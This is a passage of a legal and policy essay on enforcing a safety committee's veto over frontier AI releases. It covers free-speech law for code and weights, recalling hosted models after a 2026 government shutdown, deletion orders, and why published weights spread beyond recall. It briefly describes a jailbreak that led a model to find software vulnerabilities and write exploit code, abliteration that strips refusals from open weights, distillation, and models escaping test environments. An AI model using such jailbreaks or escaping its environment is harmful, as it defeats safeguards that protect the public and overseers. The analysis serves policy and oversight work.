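- In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a mathematician wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program without an export license. Source code is the version of a program that people write and read. The Ninth Circuit ruled for him because cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas to each other. It gave no opinion on object code, the version that a computer runs, and it later withdrew the whole decision for a rehearing that never took place.
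- In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code generally. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but which musicians use to communicate.
- In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit held that both kinds of code can be speech between programmers. It still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, because the law was aimed at what the program did and not at any idea it expressed.

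*Corley* shows that a developer can establish that its code is speech and still lose. The court applied intermediate scrutiny, under which the government needs an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and may not burden substantially more speech than that interest requires. Preventing mass casualties is clearly important enough. The parties would argue about whether a complete ban on release was broader than necessary, for example if a filter could have fixed the problem.

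The most recent appeals court ruling makes it harder to reach even that stage. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for 3D-printing guns. In 2018 New Jersey's attorney general ordered it to stop supplying them to state residents, and the legislature then made it a crime to distribute such files to anyone in the state who lacked a manufacturer's license (*Is Code Protected Speech?*, Richmond Journal of Law and Technology, 2026). The company sued, and on 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit ruled against it in an opinion by Judge Cheryl Krause.

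In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Krause (2026) rejected the idea that all code is speech. She wrote that the First Amendment doesn't cover purely functional code, and that whoever claims its protection must show that a particular use of the code expresses or communicates something. A court should consider the kind of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, for what purpose, and what the code conveys. She borrowed an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, who had pointed out that robbing a bank is a very instructive way to teach someone how to do it, though that doesn't give anyone a right to rob one.

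The company lost because it hadn't given the court enough facts. It claimed that all its files had scientific, artistic and political value but didn't explain what the individual files did, and it turned down a chance to add detail. The court also accepted that code can be speech, so Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) treats the ruling as an opening for technology companies. A frontier developer would include enough facts in its complaint.

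The Supreme Court may settle the question. In its petition, Defense Distributed (2026) argued that the ruling created a split between the appeals courts, and asked whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more". The Court requested a response from New Jersey, which opposed the petition on 25 November 2026 (Supreme Court docket, *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport*, 2026). As of 2 December, the Court had not decided whether to hear the case.

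### Published weights and hosted answers

Under Krause's test, weights are a poor candidate for speech because people don't read them. This applies even when a developer posts them for the world, as in case W, though posting looks more like publishing than selling access to a service does, and researchers do share weights alongside their papers. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, compares the source code of a toy model, which a beginner can follow, with the model's weights, which even an expert can't interpret by looking at them. The main use of weights is to make a machine do something. Mark and Scher likewise compare weights to object code, and Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, conclude that distributing them is conduct.

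The developer's best reply is that scientists do study weights, even if they need software to do it. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a model represent. The digital-rights group CDT (2024) told a federal agency that the First Amendment might require it to tailor any limits on open models. EFF, which represented Bernstein, applied its old argument that "code is speech" to AI in 2026, when it criticized the export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Neither argument shows that weights communicate ideas as source code does, but a developer that released its weights for researchers, with a technical paper, would have enough facts to keep a judge from dismissing the claim at the start.

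Rozenshtein allows two exceptions. Someone might distribute weights as a protest against AI regulation, which would be expressive. The government could still win under a test much like the one in *Corley*. A ban on weights might also interfere with people's right to use the model, just as a ban on selling a video game would violate players' rights even though nobody reads the game's object code. He answers that most people use models through the cloud and don't need the weights.

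That answer helps the developer in case H, where the veto cuts people off from text they want to read. Listeners, like speakers, have First Amendment rights. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) treats it as obvious that the words a chatbot produces are speech. Mark and Scher think courts will probably protect a model's output as the amplified speech of the person using it, but not as the model's own. The law professor Peter Salib sees less protection. He considers a model closer to a loudspeaker, a tool that helps people speak, so regulating it triggers First Amendment review, but a weaker kind.

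The claim for hosted access seems somewhat better, but it is still not very strong, because a veto on one model leaves users with every other model, including the developer's previous one. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that would close a platform with about 170 million American users unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied and found that the law passed intermediate scrutiny.

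The developer's defense also depends on why the committee blocked the model. If the committee blocks a model because it writes instructions for making a pathogen, the developer will say that the state objects to the content of speech. That triggers strict scrutiny, which requires the restriction to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive it. If the committee blocks a model because it breaks into computers or escapes from a test environment, the state is objecting to what the model does. Mark and Scher, who favor restricting dangerous models, think the government could win even under strict scrutiny. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government ban teaching peaceful dispute resolution to designated terrorist groups without proof that either of the two groups in the case was about to attack the United States.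 The analogy is reasonable for biological weapons and weaker for loss of control over AI, where there is less evidence to show a judge.

### Safeguards for a licensing scheme

If releasing a model is speech, the veto must also meet procedural requirements. Ronald Freedman, who ran a theater in Baltimore, showed a film in 1962 without first submitting it to Maryland's censors. The state agreed that it would have licensed the film, but the Supreme Court still reversed his conviction in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) because the law let censors hold up a film for too long without a judge's review. The Court held that the censor must go to court and prove that the film is unprotected. Any restraint before the ruling must be brief and only preserve the status quo, and the court must rule promptly. Mark and Scher add that, under related cases, a licensing law must contain clear standards for approval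 and refusal.

A veto that stands until the developer appeals would fail this test, because the developer, not the state, would have to start the case. A legislature could fix that by requiring the enforcer to defend each veto in court within, say, five days, and by letting the veto lapse if no judge has ruled within a month. The FRONTIER Act only partly fixes this, because it leaves even constitutional claims for the developer to bring.

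These safeguards would require the state to justify the committee's judgment to a judge, which making the breach the offense was supposed to avoid. But the judge would review that judgment in the first weeks, while the model was still unreleased, rather than a year after a defiant release. Congress might not need the safeguards, because the Court held in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) that permit schemes that don't depend on the content of speech can do without them. But nobody knows whether a court would put a veto on AI models in that category, and it could strike down a law without the safeguards the first time a developer challenged it.

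### Public power in private hands

A safety committee consists of private citizens who were neither elected nor appointed by an official, yet its veto would make a lawful product launch illegal. Under the private non-delegation doctrine, Congress can't give government power to private parties unless a government body keeps control of it.

The doctrine's main precedent is *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). A federal law let the producers of two-thirds of the country's coal, together with a majority of the miners, set working hours for every mine. The Supreme Court struck this down as "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because the producers could impose rules on competitors whose interests conflicted with theirs. Congress then passed a new coal law that let local boards of producers propose prices but left the decision to a federal commission, and the Court upheld it in 1940.

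The D.C. Circuit applied the doctrine in 2024 to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that polices US stockbrokers. Almost every brokerage must belong to it, so expulsion puts a firm out of business. FINRA accused one member, Alpine Securities, of violating an earlier order and tried to expel it in an expedited proceeding. Stradley's *D.C. Circuit Ruling* reports that the court barred the expulsion until the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government agency that supervises FINRA, had fully reviewed its merits or Alpine had let the deadline for requesting review pass. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) gives the underlying rule that an accountable agency must have final authority to approve, reject or modify what the private body does.

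The court treated expulsion differently from lesser penalties. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, an expelled brokerage would have to close at once, and a later SEC ruling in the brokerage's favor couldn't undo that. A release veto looks more like a lesser penalty, because it holds up one product while the company keeps running. The developer would answer that a six-month delay can make it lose a market permanently. *Alpine* was also only a preliminary ruling on which side was likely to win.

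Later decisions have been more favorable to private bodies that have a real supervisor. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court allowed a private company to calculate the budget of a telephone subsidy program because the Federal Communications Commission makes the final decision. Appeals courts had disagreed about whether a private horseracing authority could investigate and penalize people when a federal agency reviewed its decisions only afterwards. In June 2025, the Supreme Court vacated those rulings and sent the cases back to be reconsidered in light of *Consumers' Research*.

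The legislature also has an argument that FINRA lacked, because a safety committee governs only its own company and, unlike the coal producers, has no power over competitors. US law already requires listed companies to have independent audit committees with authority over the outside auditor, and nobody treats those committees as an arm of government. But a company doesn't face heavy penalties, and its executives don't face prosecution, merely for disagreeing with its audit committee. A veto looks more like public power as the penalties behind it get stronger.

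Government review would cure most of this. An agency such as the Commerce Department could have the power to confirm, change or cancel each veto after examining the evidence itself. The veto would hold for a short fixed period, perhaps ten days, and only a confirmed veto would carry penalties. The agency would need staff who can evaluate a frontier model, because a review that approved every veto automatically would invite the same challenge.

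Making the committee part of the government would create a different problem. Under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, only the president, a court or the head of a department can appoint officials with significant federal authority, so a company can't choose them. Alpine raised this argument as an alternative, and the D.C. Circuit didn't rule on it. If the agency makes the binding decision and the committee only starts the process, the law avoids both objections. A state veto law would face separate limits under that state's constitution, and some state courts are stricter about private power than federal courts are.

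### Rivals were about to release something as dangerous

The developer's last argument is that the veto would have protected nobody. If a competitor was going to launch an equally capable model within a week, attackers would have had access to one anyway, and waiting would only have let a less careful company take the market. Defenders would also have gone without a useful tool. EFF made both points about the June 2026 export controls, arguing that other companies were catching up with Mythos and citing security experts who warned that the controls kept defenders from the best models.

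Companies have already written versions of this idea into their own rules. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks, to say that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

The argument has some force as policy but is weak as a defense to a breach. The nearest legal doctrine is necessity, which excuses someone who breaks the law to prevent a greater and imminent harm when no lawful option remains. Lost sales are not that kind of harm, and the developer had the lawful option of appealing. The Supreme Court added in *United States v. Oakland Cannabis Buyers' Cooperative* (2001) that necessity can't succeed where the legislature has already weighed the competing values, and a legislature that creates a release veto knows that AI companies compete.

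The argument also depends on a prediction that competitors will release their models, which the developer can make more likely by releasing its own. If each of three companies could release a vetoed model because the other two were about to, no veto would bind any of them. A competitor under the same law has its own committee, which might stop its launch.

It makes more sense for the committee to hear the argument before any release. A developer with evidence that an equally dangerous model is already public, especially one with published weights, could ask the committee to reconsider within a few days. The same evidence might reduce a penalty later, or weaken the enforcer's claim that an injunction would prevent serious harm. A rival's plan to launch shouldn't count for much at either stage.

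### What a court order changes

All these defenses become much weaker if a judge has ordered the developer to stop. Under the collateral bar rule, a person who disobeys an injunction generally can't defend against a contempt charge by arguing that the injunction was invalid. The person has to obey it while asking a court to lift it.

The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967). On 10 April 1963, officials in Birmingham, Alabama, obtained a state court injunction forbidding civil rights leaders to hold marches without a city permit. Martin Luther King Jr. and others marched anyway on Good Friday and Easter Sunday, and the judge sentenced each of them to five days in jail and a $50 fine. He refused to consider their argument that the injunction and the permit ordinance violated the First Amendment, because they had not asked him to lift the injunction before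 marching. The Supreme Court upheld his decision, though it acknowledged that both the injunction and the ordinance raised substantial constitutional questions.

Two years later, the Court considered the same Good Friday march in *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham* (1969). Fred Shuttlesworth had been one of the losing marchers in *Walker*, but this time he was charged with marching without a permit. He won because the ordinance gave officials too much discretion over who could march. The Court held that a person may ignore an unconstitutional licensing law and challenge it when prosecuted, as Freedman had done with his film.

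A release veto on its own puts the developer in Shuttlesworth's position. It can ship, wait for the state to sue, and then argue that the veto was an unconstitutional restraint or an improper use of private power, unless the statute validly bars those arguments. A temporary restraining order puts the developer in King's position. An order obtained in an afternoon can therefore help the enforcer more than a veto that took the committee months of careful work, even if both forbid the same release.

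In case H, an order on the second day still has this effect, and from then on each day of service is contempt, whatever is wrong with the veto. In case W, an order that late adds little, because contempt applies only to what the developer does after it learns of the order.

*Walker* left room for exceptions to this rule where the court lacked jurisdiction, where the injunction was "transparently invalid", or where the defendant had challenged it and met with delay or frustration. A developer would probably argue that the injunction was transparently invalid. The First Circuit excused the *Providence Journal* for defying an order that the court considered a transparently invalid prior restraint, though it said that publishers should normally seek emergency relief from a higher court first. The law on weights is so unsettled that a developer would find it hard to show that an order against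 publishing them was transparently invalid.

An enforcer with a choice of court should prefer federal court. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, whose state courts don't follow the collateral bar rule and let a defendant contest an injunction's constitutionality in the contempt case. Even in federal court, if a higher court later finds the injunction invalid, fines meant to compel obedience or compensate someone are normally cancelled too, and only punishment for the past disobedience stands. The collateral bar rule doesn't cover an agency's stop order, so an agency that has served one should still go to a judge the same day.

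### The position in Europe and Britain

European law gives a regulator's decision some of the force that US law reserves for a court order. If the European Commission used Article 93 of the EU AI Act to order the withdrawal of a general-purpose model, the decision would bind the developer as soon as it was notified. The developer would have about two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision. Suing doesn't suspend the decision, although the court can suspend it in urgent cases. A company that clearly could have sued but let the deadline pass normally can't dispute the decision's validity later, as the Court of Justice held in *TWD Textilwerke Deggendorf* (1994).

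British courts presume the opposite, that a defendant may argue the rule it broke was invalid. But in *R v Wicks* (1997), the House of Lords refused to hear that argument from a man who had ignored a planning notice requiring him to take down part of a building. The notice was addressed to him personally, and the statute had given him a way to appeal. A veto addressed to one developer, with a right of appeal, would closely resemble that notice, so a British court would probably punish the breach without reopening the committee's decision.

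## Can a model served over an API be taken back?

The developer in case H can end access to its model within hours. Doing so achieves most of what a recall would, but it doesn't affect copies of the weights that the developer doesn't control.

The only known case of a government forcing frontier models offline is the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. No safety committee had vetoed either model, and Anthropic obeyed the order. The case is therefore good evidence of how quickly a developer can withdraw a hosted model, but weak evidence of what would happen if a developer refused.

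### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic launched both models on Tuesday, 9 June. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government the date several times and nobody had objected. On Thursday evening Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, called officials about a report by its own researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the technique led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

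Officials spent hours on Friday trying unsuccessfully to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat. Fable 5 was still online when the deadline passed. The Commerce Department's written directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

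Anthropic kept the model running through several hours of requests, then withdrew it less than five hours after receiving a legal order. The two sides disagree about the talks before the order. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. Anthropic considered the flaw minor. On either account, it took the order to get the model withdrawn. That same month, OpenAI limited the rollout of GPT-5.6 after only a request, though Perez notes that it complied under protest. But OpenAI hadn't yet launched that model to the public, so it didn't have to cut off a large number of users.

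The directive required a license before Anthropic could provide either model to any foreign person, including foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It didn't forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic shut everyone out because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An internet address may show roughly where a user is, but not the user's nationality. Many people also use a model through another company's software built on the API, so the developer may not know who they are.

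A release veto would be simpler to obey than an export control because it would apply to everybody. Export controls are also a poor substitute for a veto because they restrict only some users. A developer that checked its users' citizenship could have kept selling Fable 5 to Americans without breaking the order.

Anthropic complied, but objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given no specific details of its concern and only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It argued that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that applying this standard to everyone would stop almost all new releases. When Anthropic later ran its own tests, every model it tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

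Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But Katie Moussouris, who heads the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to the report's contents. The government hasn't published the evidence that would let outsiders judge. Anthropic did accept that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as a statute sets out a fair and transparent process.

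Access came back in stages. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes how, on 26 June, the department dropped the Mythos 5 license requirement for a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

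Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists the conditions that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out in a letter seen by Reuters. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if the company fell short or circumstances changed. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* criticizes the private negotiation behind these terms, which left the next developer with no clear guidance. A committee's procedure for clearing repaired models should therefore be public. Clearing Fable 5 took less than three weeks, but the reported flaw was narrow and the developer wanted to fix it.

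### A legal basis that nobody tested

The department acted through an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a license for a particular transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but none was nearly as broad as this one. The letter to Anthropic relied on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation about items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. This second ground fits the order poorly,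 because the order also covered every user in Canada.

More fundamentally, using a hosted model may not be an export at all. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable 5 receives answers, not weights or source code. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department treated remote access to cloud software as outside export controls. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests its members didn't think the department already had that power.

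Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers that the department might respond that access gradually transfers the technology itself through distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. The essay finds this hard to reconcile with the department's own rules, which don't treat giving a foreign national object code as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it.

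No court decided the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. It dropped the suit after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Anthropic negotiated, but a developer determined to keep its model online would probably have challenged the letter, and it might have won. A veto statute that expressly included hosted access would remove the argument that the law does not cover it.

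The department could move quickly partly because it did not put the directive through an interagency review. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export-control bureau, confirmed this to a House committee in July and said no such review was needed, according to S&P Global (2026). He denied that the decision rested on a phone call and said the government makes its own assessments of frontier models.

### Who usually takes AI products down

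Anthropic was unusual in withdrawing a model under government orders. Companies usually remove their own AI products without a government order. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) examined how people responded to 1,060 incidents from AIAAIC, a public repository of harms involving AI and automation. Someone removed content or recalled a product in 121 incidents, about 11 percent. AI companies took part in 97 of those removals and regulators in 20. A separate category, for products or features discontinued permanently or for a long time, included 47 incidents, and AI companies acted in 39.

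These counts are rough. "Removal" includes taking down a single image or video as well as recalling a product, and some of the regulators may have been public bodies withdrawing AI that they themselves used. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, also did most of the classification. It matched human coding on the action 87 percent of the time and on who took it 79 percent of the time. Still, such errors can't easily explain the gap between 97 and 20, which is consistent with Perez's finding that private decisions were the most common kind of stop. Regulators have little practice in forcing out a product that its maker wants to keep selling.

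### Withdrawal and recall in the EU

The EU AI Act contains the clearest power to take back a general-purpose model. Article 3 defines withdrawal as a measure that aims to prevent an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market. A recall aims to get a system back from the organizations using it, disable it, or take it out of service. Closing an API does both, since new customers can't buy access and existing customers lose it. Article 3 defines these terms for AI systems, but Article 93 applies them to general-purpose models, which leaves some room to argue about what recalling a model means. For a hosted model, the practical result is much the same either way.

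Under Article 93(1)(c), the European Commission may request that a provider restrict the supply of a model, withdraw it or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission would normally build a case first, for which it can demand documents, evaluate the model itself or through independent experts, and open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. The Commission must generally give the provider at least ten working days to respond before imposing a measure, but can skip this in urgent cases.

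In case H, the model could therefore stay online for several weeks unless the Commission treated the release as urgent. Breaching a committee's veto wouldn't in itself be a ground for withdrawal, but the Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A committee's written finding that a model was too dangerous to release would be strong evidence that the provider hadn't done so.

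If the provider ignored the request, the Commission could fine it but could not switch the model off itself. The measure would also cover only the EU market, so the developer could keep serving users elsewhere. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, and the Commission doesn't appear to have publicly ordered a withdrawal under Article 93.

### What a shutdown leaves behind

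A shutdown can't take back the answers that attackers already have, but the developer's records can help limit the damage. Anthropic required customer data to be kept for 30 days for Fable 5 so that it could investigate jailbreaks. With records like these, a developer could look for dangerous answers and warn the owners of vulnerable software. A stop order should forbid the developer from deleting its logs, because a 30-day retention period could run out while the veto is still in dispute.

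A rival can also keep training its own model on answers it collected before the shutdown. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Anthropic has repeatedly accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of extracting its models' abilities in this way. The FRONTIER Act has a rule on models trained on a restricted model's outputs, but a US court would struggle to reach a foreign laboratory that hid the source of its data. Shutting the model down within days rather than months helps because it gives rivals much less time to collect answers.

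Companies other than the developer may also serve the model. Anthropic, for example, also sells its models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms. When it restored Fable 5, it reopened its own services first and said it would restore access on the three cloud platforms as quickly as possible. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised customers to check whether a vendor or secondary platform was still sending their requests to the suspended models. The order should therefore name any cloud partner that holds the weights, though a partner that refuses to cooperate is a separate problem.

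Someone might also have stolen the weights, and the developer may not know about it. Case H then becomes case W for whoever has them, and closing the API does not end their access. A shutdown also leaves the original weights on the developer's servers, where they are still worth stealing, so the developer has to keep protecting a model that no longer earns money.

Finally, if the order bans only release, the developer can still use the model internally to write code, run experiments or produce training data for its successor. It would lose sales but keep part of the competitive advantage it wanted from the model. The June directive went further by barring Anthropic's foreign employees from accessing the model. Rozenshtein warned that restricting the weights in this way could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. A better order would permit testing and repair and prohibit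 other internal uses, though the enforcer would need access to the company's records to tell which uses were allowed.

### What customers lose

Withdrawing a popular model hurts people who did nothing wrong. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, points out that the June shutdown cut off every customer worldwide, in the middle of whatever they were doing. According to Thubron, in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*, Legion claimed that each day without Fable 5 made it less likely to survive. Legion had access to the model for only three days before the shutdown, so the claim may be somewhat exaggerated, but a company can build a product around a new model very quickly.

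EFF and security professionals, including Luta Security, objected to losing a defensive tool, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter on the subject. A committee that vetoes a model for being too good at hacking will face this objection every time. The committee is better placed than a judge to weigh the objection, because it can consider before the release whether a limited program for defenders would provide most of the benefit.

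Most users lose the difference between the withdrawn model and the next best one. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed online throughout. The law firm Greenberg Traurig cautions that a business may have to review its contracts and repeat its own tests before switching, which takes time and money. Another law firm, Steptoe, concluded that nobody should let critical work depend on a single model. That is sensible advice, though small companies may find it expensive.

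Withdrawing a model also does more harm the longer it is delayed. On the first morning of case H, hardly anyone depends on the model. After three months, thousands of businesses might, and the developer could call them to testify about the damage a shutdown would cause. A developer that breaks the law should not get a stronger defense by breaking it for longer. The statute could tell judges to give no weight to the developer's own losses and make the developer refund its customers. It could also require the developer to keep its previous model available at the old price for a few months, which would probably help customers more than a refund would.

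A few users may need more time. If a hospital or an electricity grid has come to rely on the model, cutting it off without warning could cause the kind of harm the veto was supposed to prevent. California's SB 1047 left it to the developer to weigh the disruption to critical infrastructure, which is reasonable when the developer wants to shut down but gives a defiant one an excuse to keep the model running. It would be safer for the regulator to decide which users keep access, for how many days and with what monitoring. The department's June letter about Mythos 5 did something like this when it restored access for a list of named organizations. But the list came two weeks after the shutdown, which would be much too late for a hospital.

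Rasser would rather have a range of responses than a choice between doing nothing and a full shutdown. A narrow jailbreak might call for a patch and monitoring, a moderate risk for narrower access and better logs, and an acute threat for an emergency order. This makes sense for safety problems discovered after a lawful release. But after a defiant release, the milder steps rely on a developer that has just ignored its own safety committee to patch and monitor its model honestly. The enforcer would do better to order the model withdrawn first, then ease the order as the developer proves that its repairs work.

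### Ordering the developer to destroy the model

A court or agency could also order the developer to delete the weights. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has obtained model deletion orders in settlements with companies it accused of misusing people's data. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement, after disgorgement, which requires a wrongdoer to give up its profits.

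Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. In January 2021 the FTC accused it of misleading users about face recognition, which it had turned on by default for many of them, and of keeping the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. The company had also used photos from the app to develop face recognition technology that it sold to other businesses. The FTC's final order, issued that May, gave Everalbum 90 days to delete every model and algorithm developed even partly with biometric information from Ever users, and to confirm the deletion in a sworn written statement. The order may have had little effect on the business. The company, by then renamed Paravision, said it had already released a newer model that used none of those photos.

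In the Rite Aid case, the FTC extended the remedy to copies held by others. The pharmacy chain had used face recognition in hundreds of stores to look for suspected shoplifters, and the FTC alleged that false matches led employees to follow, search or publicly accuse innocent customers. In a settlement announced in December 2023, Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance. It also had to delete the images it had collected and any models derived from them, and tell outside companies that had received the images to do the same.

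These cases support deletion after a defiant release only by analogy. Both companies agreed to their orders, and in both cases the FTC alleged that the model came from data the company had collected or used improperly. A vetoed model may have been trained lawfully, and the violation is releasing it. A judge might well doubt that a general power to issue injunctions extends to destroying a lawfully made model worth billions of dollars, so the legislature would have to authorize deletion expressly.

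Compliance is also very hard to verify. An inspector can confirm that the files are gone from a given server, but not that nobody kept another copy. Copying the weights doesn't change the original, and even a very large model fits on a handful of storage drives. Copies may remain in backups, in research projects or with a cloud partner. Before deleting the vetoed model, the developer could also train a smaller one on its answers and present the result as new work. Investigators could compare the two models' behavior, but similar answers wouldn't prove where the new model came from.

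The sworn statement helps because the person who signs it can be prosecuted for lying, and an employee who knows about a hidden copy can expose the lie. Serving a frontier model to many users takes a lot of specialized hardware, so a developer would find it harder to sell access to a supposedly deleted model than to hide the files. These checks make cheating riskier, but they can't prove that every copy is gone.

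Deletion does have one advantage over a shutdown in case H. If the developer complies, it can no longer use the model internally, and thieves can no longer steal it. In case W, deletion would achieve almost nothing, since the developer could download the weights again.

The main objection to deletion is that nobody can undo it. If an appeal shows that the veto was wrong, the developer will have lost a model that may have taken months to train. Investigators would also lose their best evidence. An intermediate order could require the developer to delete its working copies and leave one encrypted copy with a custodian appointed by the court. Researchers could examine that copy under supervision, and the court could postpone its destruction until the developer had no appeals left.

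## What can be done once the weights are public?

In case W, the developer can take down its own posting, but neither it nor a court can get back the copies other people have saved. The law can still make the model harder to find and more expensive to run, and it can make the developer pay to protect the people it has put at risk. These measures could prevent a lot of casual misuse, but they would do little against a determined group that saved the files soon after release.

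### Why nobody can recall the files

Even the largest models are easy to copy. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K3 in July 2026. TechInformed reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. At four bits each, they would take up about 1.4 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Downloading them would take a little over three hours on a fast home connection of one gigabit per second, or about 20 minutes on a ten-gigabit line at a university.

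The copies then spread in ways the developer can't track. Some people upload the files to other websites, known as mirrors. Others use BitTorrent, a peer-to-peer system in which everyone downloading a file also sends pieces of it to other users. Since BitTorrent doesn't need a central server, closing the original download page doesn't stop the sharing. The model stays available as long as the connected users have a complete copy between them.

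People also alter the model by compressing it to run on cheaper machines, fine-tuning it, or merging its weights with those of another model. Each change produces a different file, which a search for exact copies will miss. One popular alteration, called abliteration, edits the weights so that the model stops refusing requests. Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026).

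Only one person has to remove the safeguards from each model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a professional team can do this and publish the result for ordinary users to run. It also acknowledges that nobody can reverse the release of weights. This admission is notable because one of the two organizations behind the framework, Z.AI, publishes the weights of its own GLM models.

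The developer can't remotely disable copies of the weights. A phone maker can push an update because its phones regularly contact its servers, but weights are a file of numbers. Other people write the software that runs them, and it works without an internet connection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that the developer can't guarantee that users will adopt a corrected version. Researchers are working on weights that run only with an authorized key, but a developer would have to build that in before release.

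### What happened when developers tried

Meta made the most serious attempt to pull back a model. On 24 February 2023 it offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access. *Runaway LLaMA* recounts that about a week later someone posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package on the message board 4chan, and users put copies on Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub. Meta sent copyright takedown requests. According to Vice, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, shared a notice about one of them.

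On 20 March, Meta (2023) asked GitHub to remove llama-dl, a repository that helped people download LLaMA, and said that most or all of its forks (copies made by other GitHub users) also infringed its rights. GitHub applied the request to the entire network of 403 repositories. It could do this in response to a single letter because it tracks which repositories are forks of others. It had no such record of the files on people's own computers, and the torrent kept circulating. By the end of March, outside researchers had built Vicuna, a chatbot fine-tuned from LLaMA. In July, Meta itself published the weights of the next version, Llama 2.

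Microsoft's withdrawal of WizardLM-2 is closer to case W, because the model hadn't passed the company's own safety review. Microsoft researchers published the weights in April 2024, but the team had missed a required test for toxic output, so they deleted the weights a few hours later. By then, several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media. Companies that sell access to open models later offered it too. The model spread even though Microsoft acted faster than most courts could and, unlike a defiant developer, wanted it taken down.

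In August 2024, Runway, which makes video-generation software, deleted the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, 22 months after publishing it there, and gave no public explanation. The deletion broke some software that fetched the files from Runway's page, until users uploaded copies elsewhere and pointed the software to them. It mainly inconvenienced people who were using the model openly and hadn't kept a copy.

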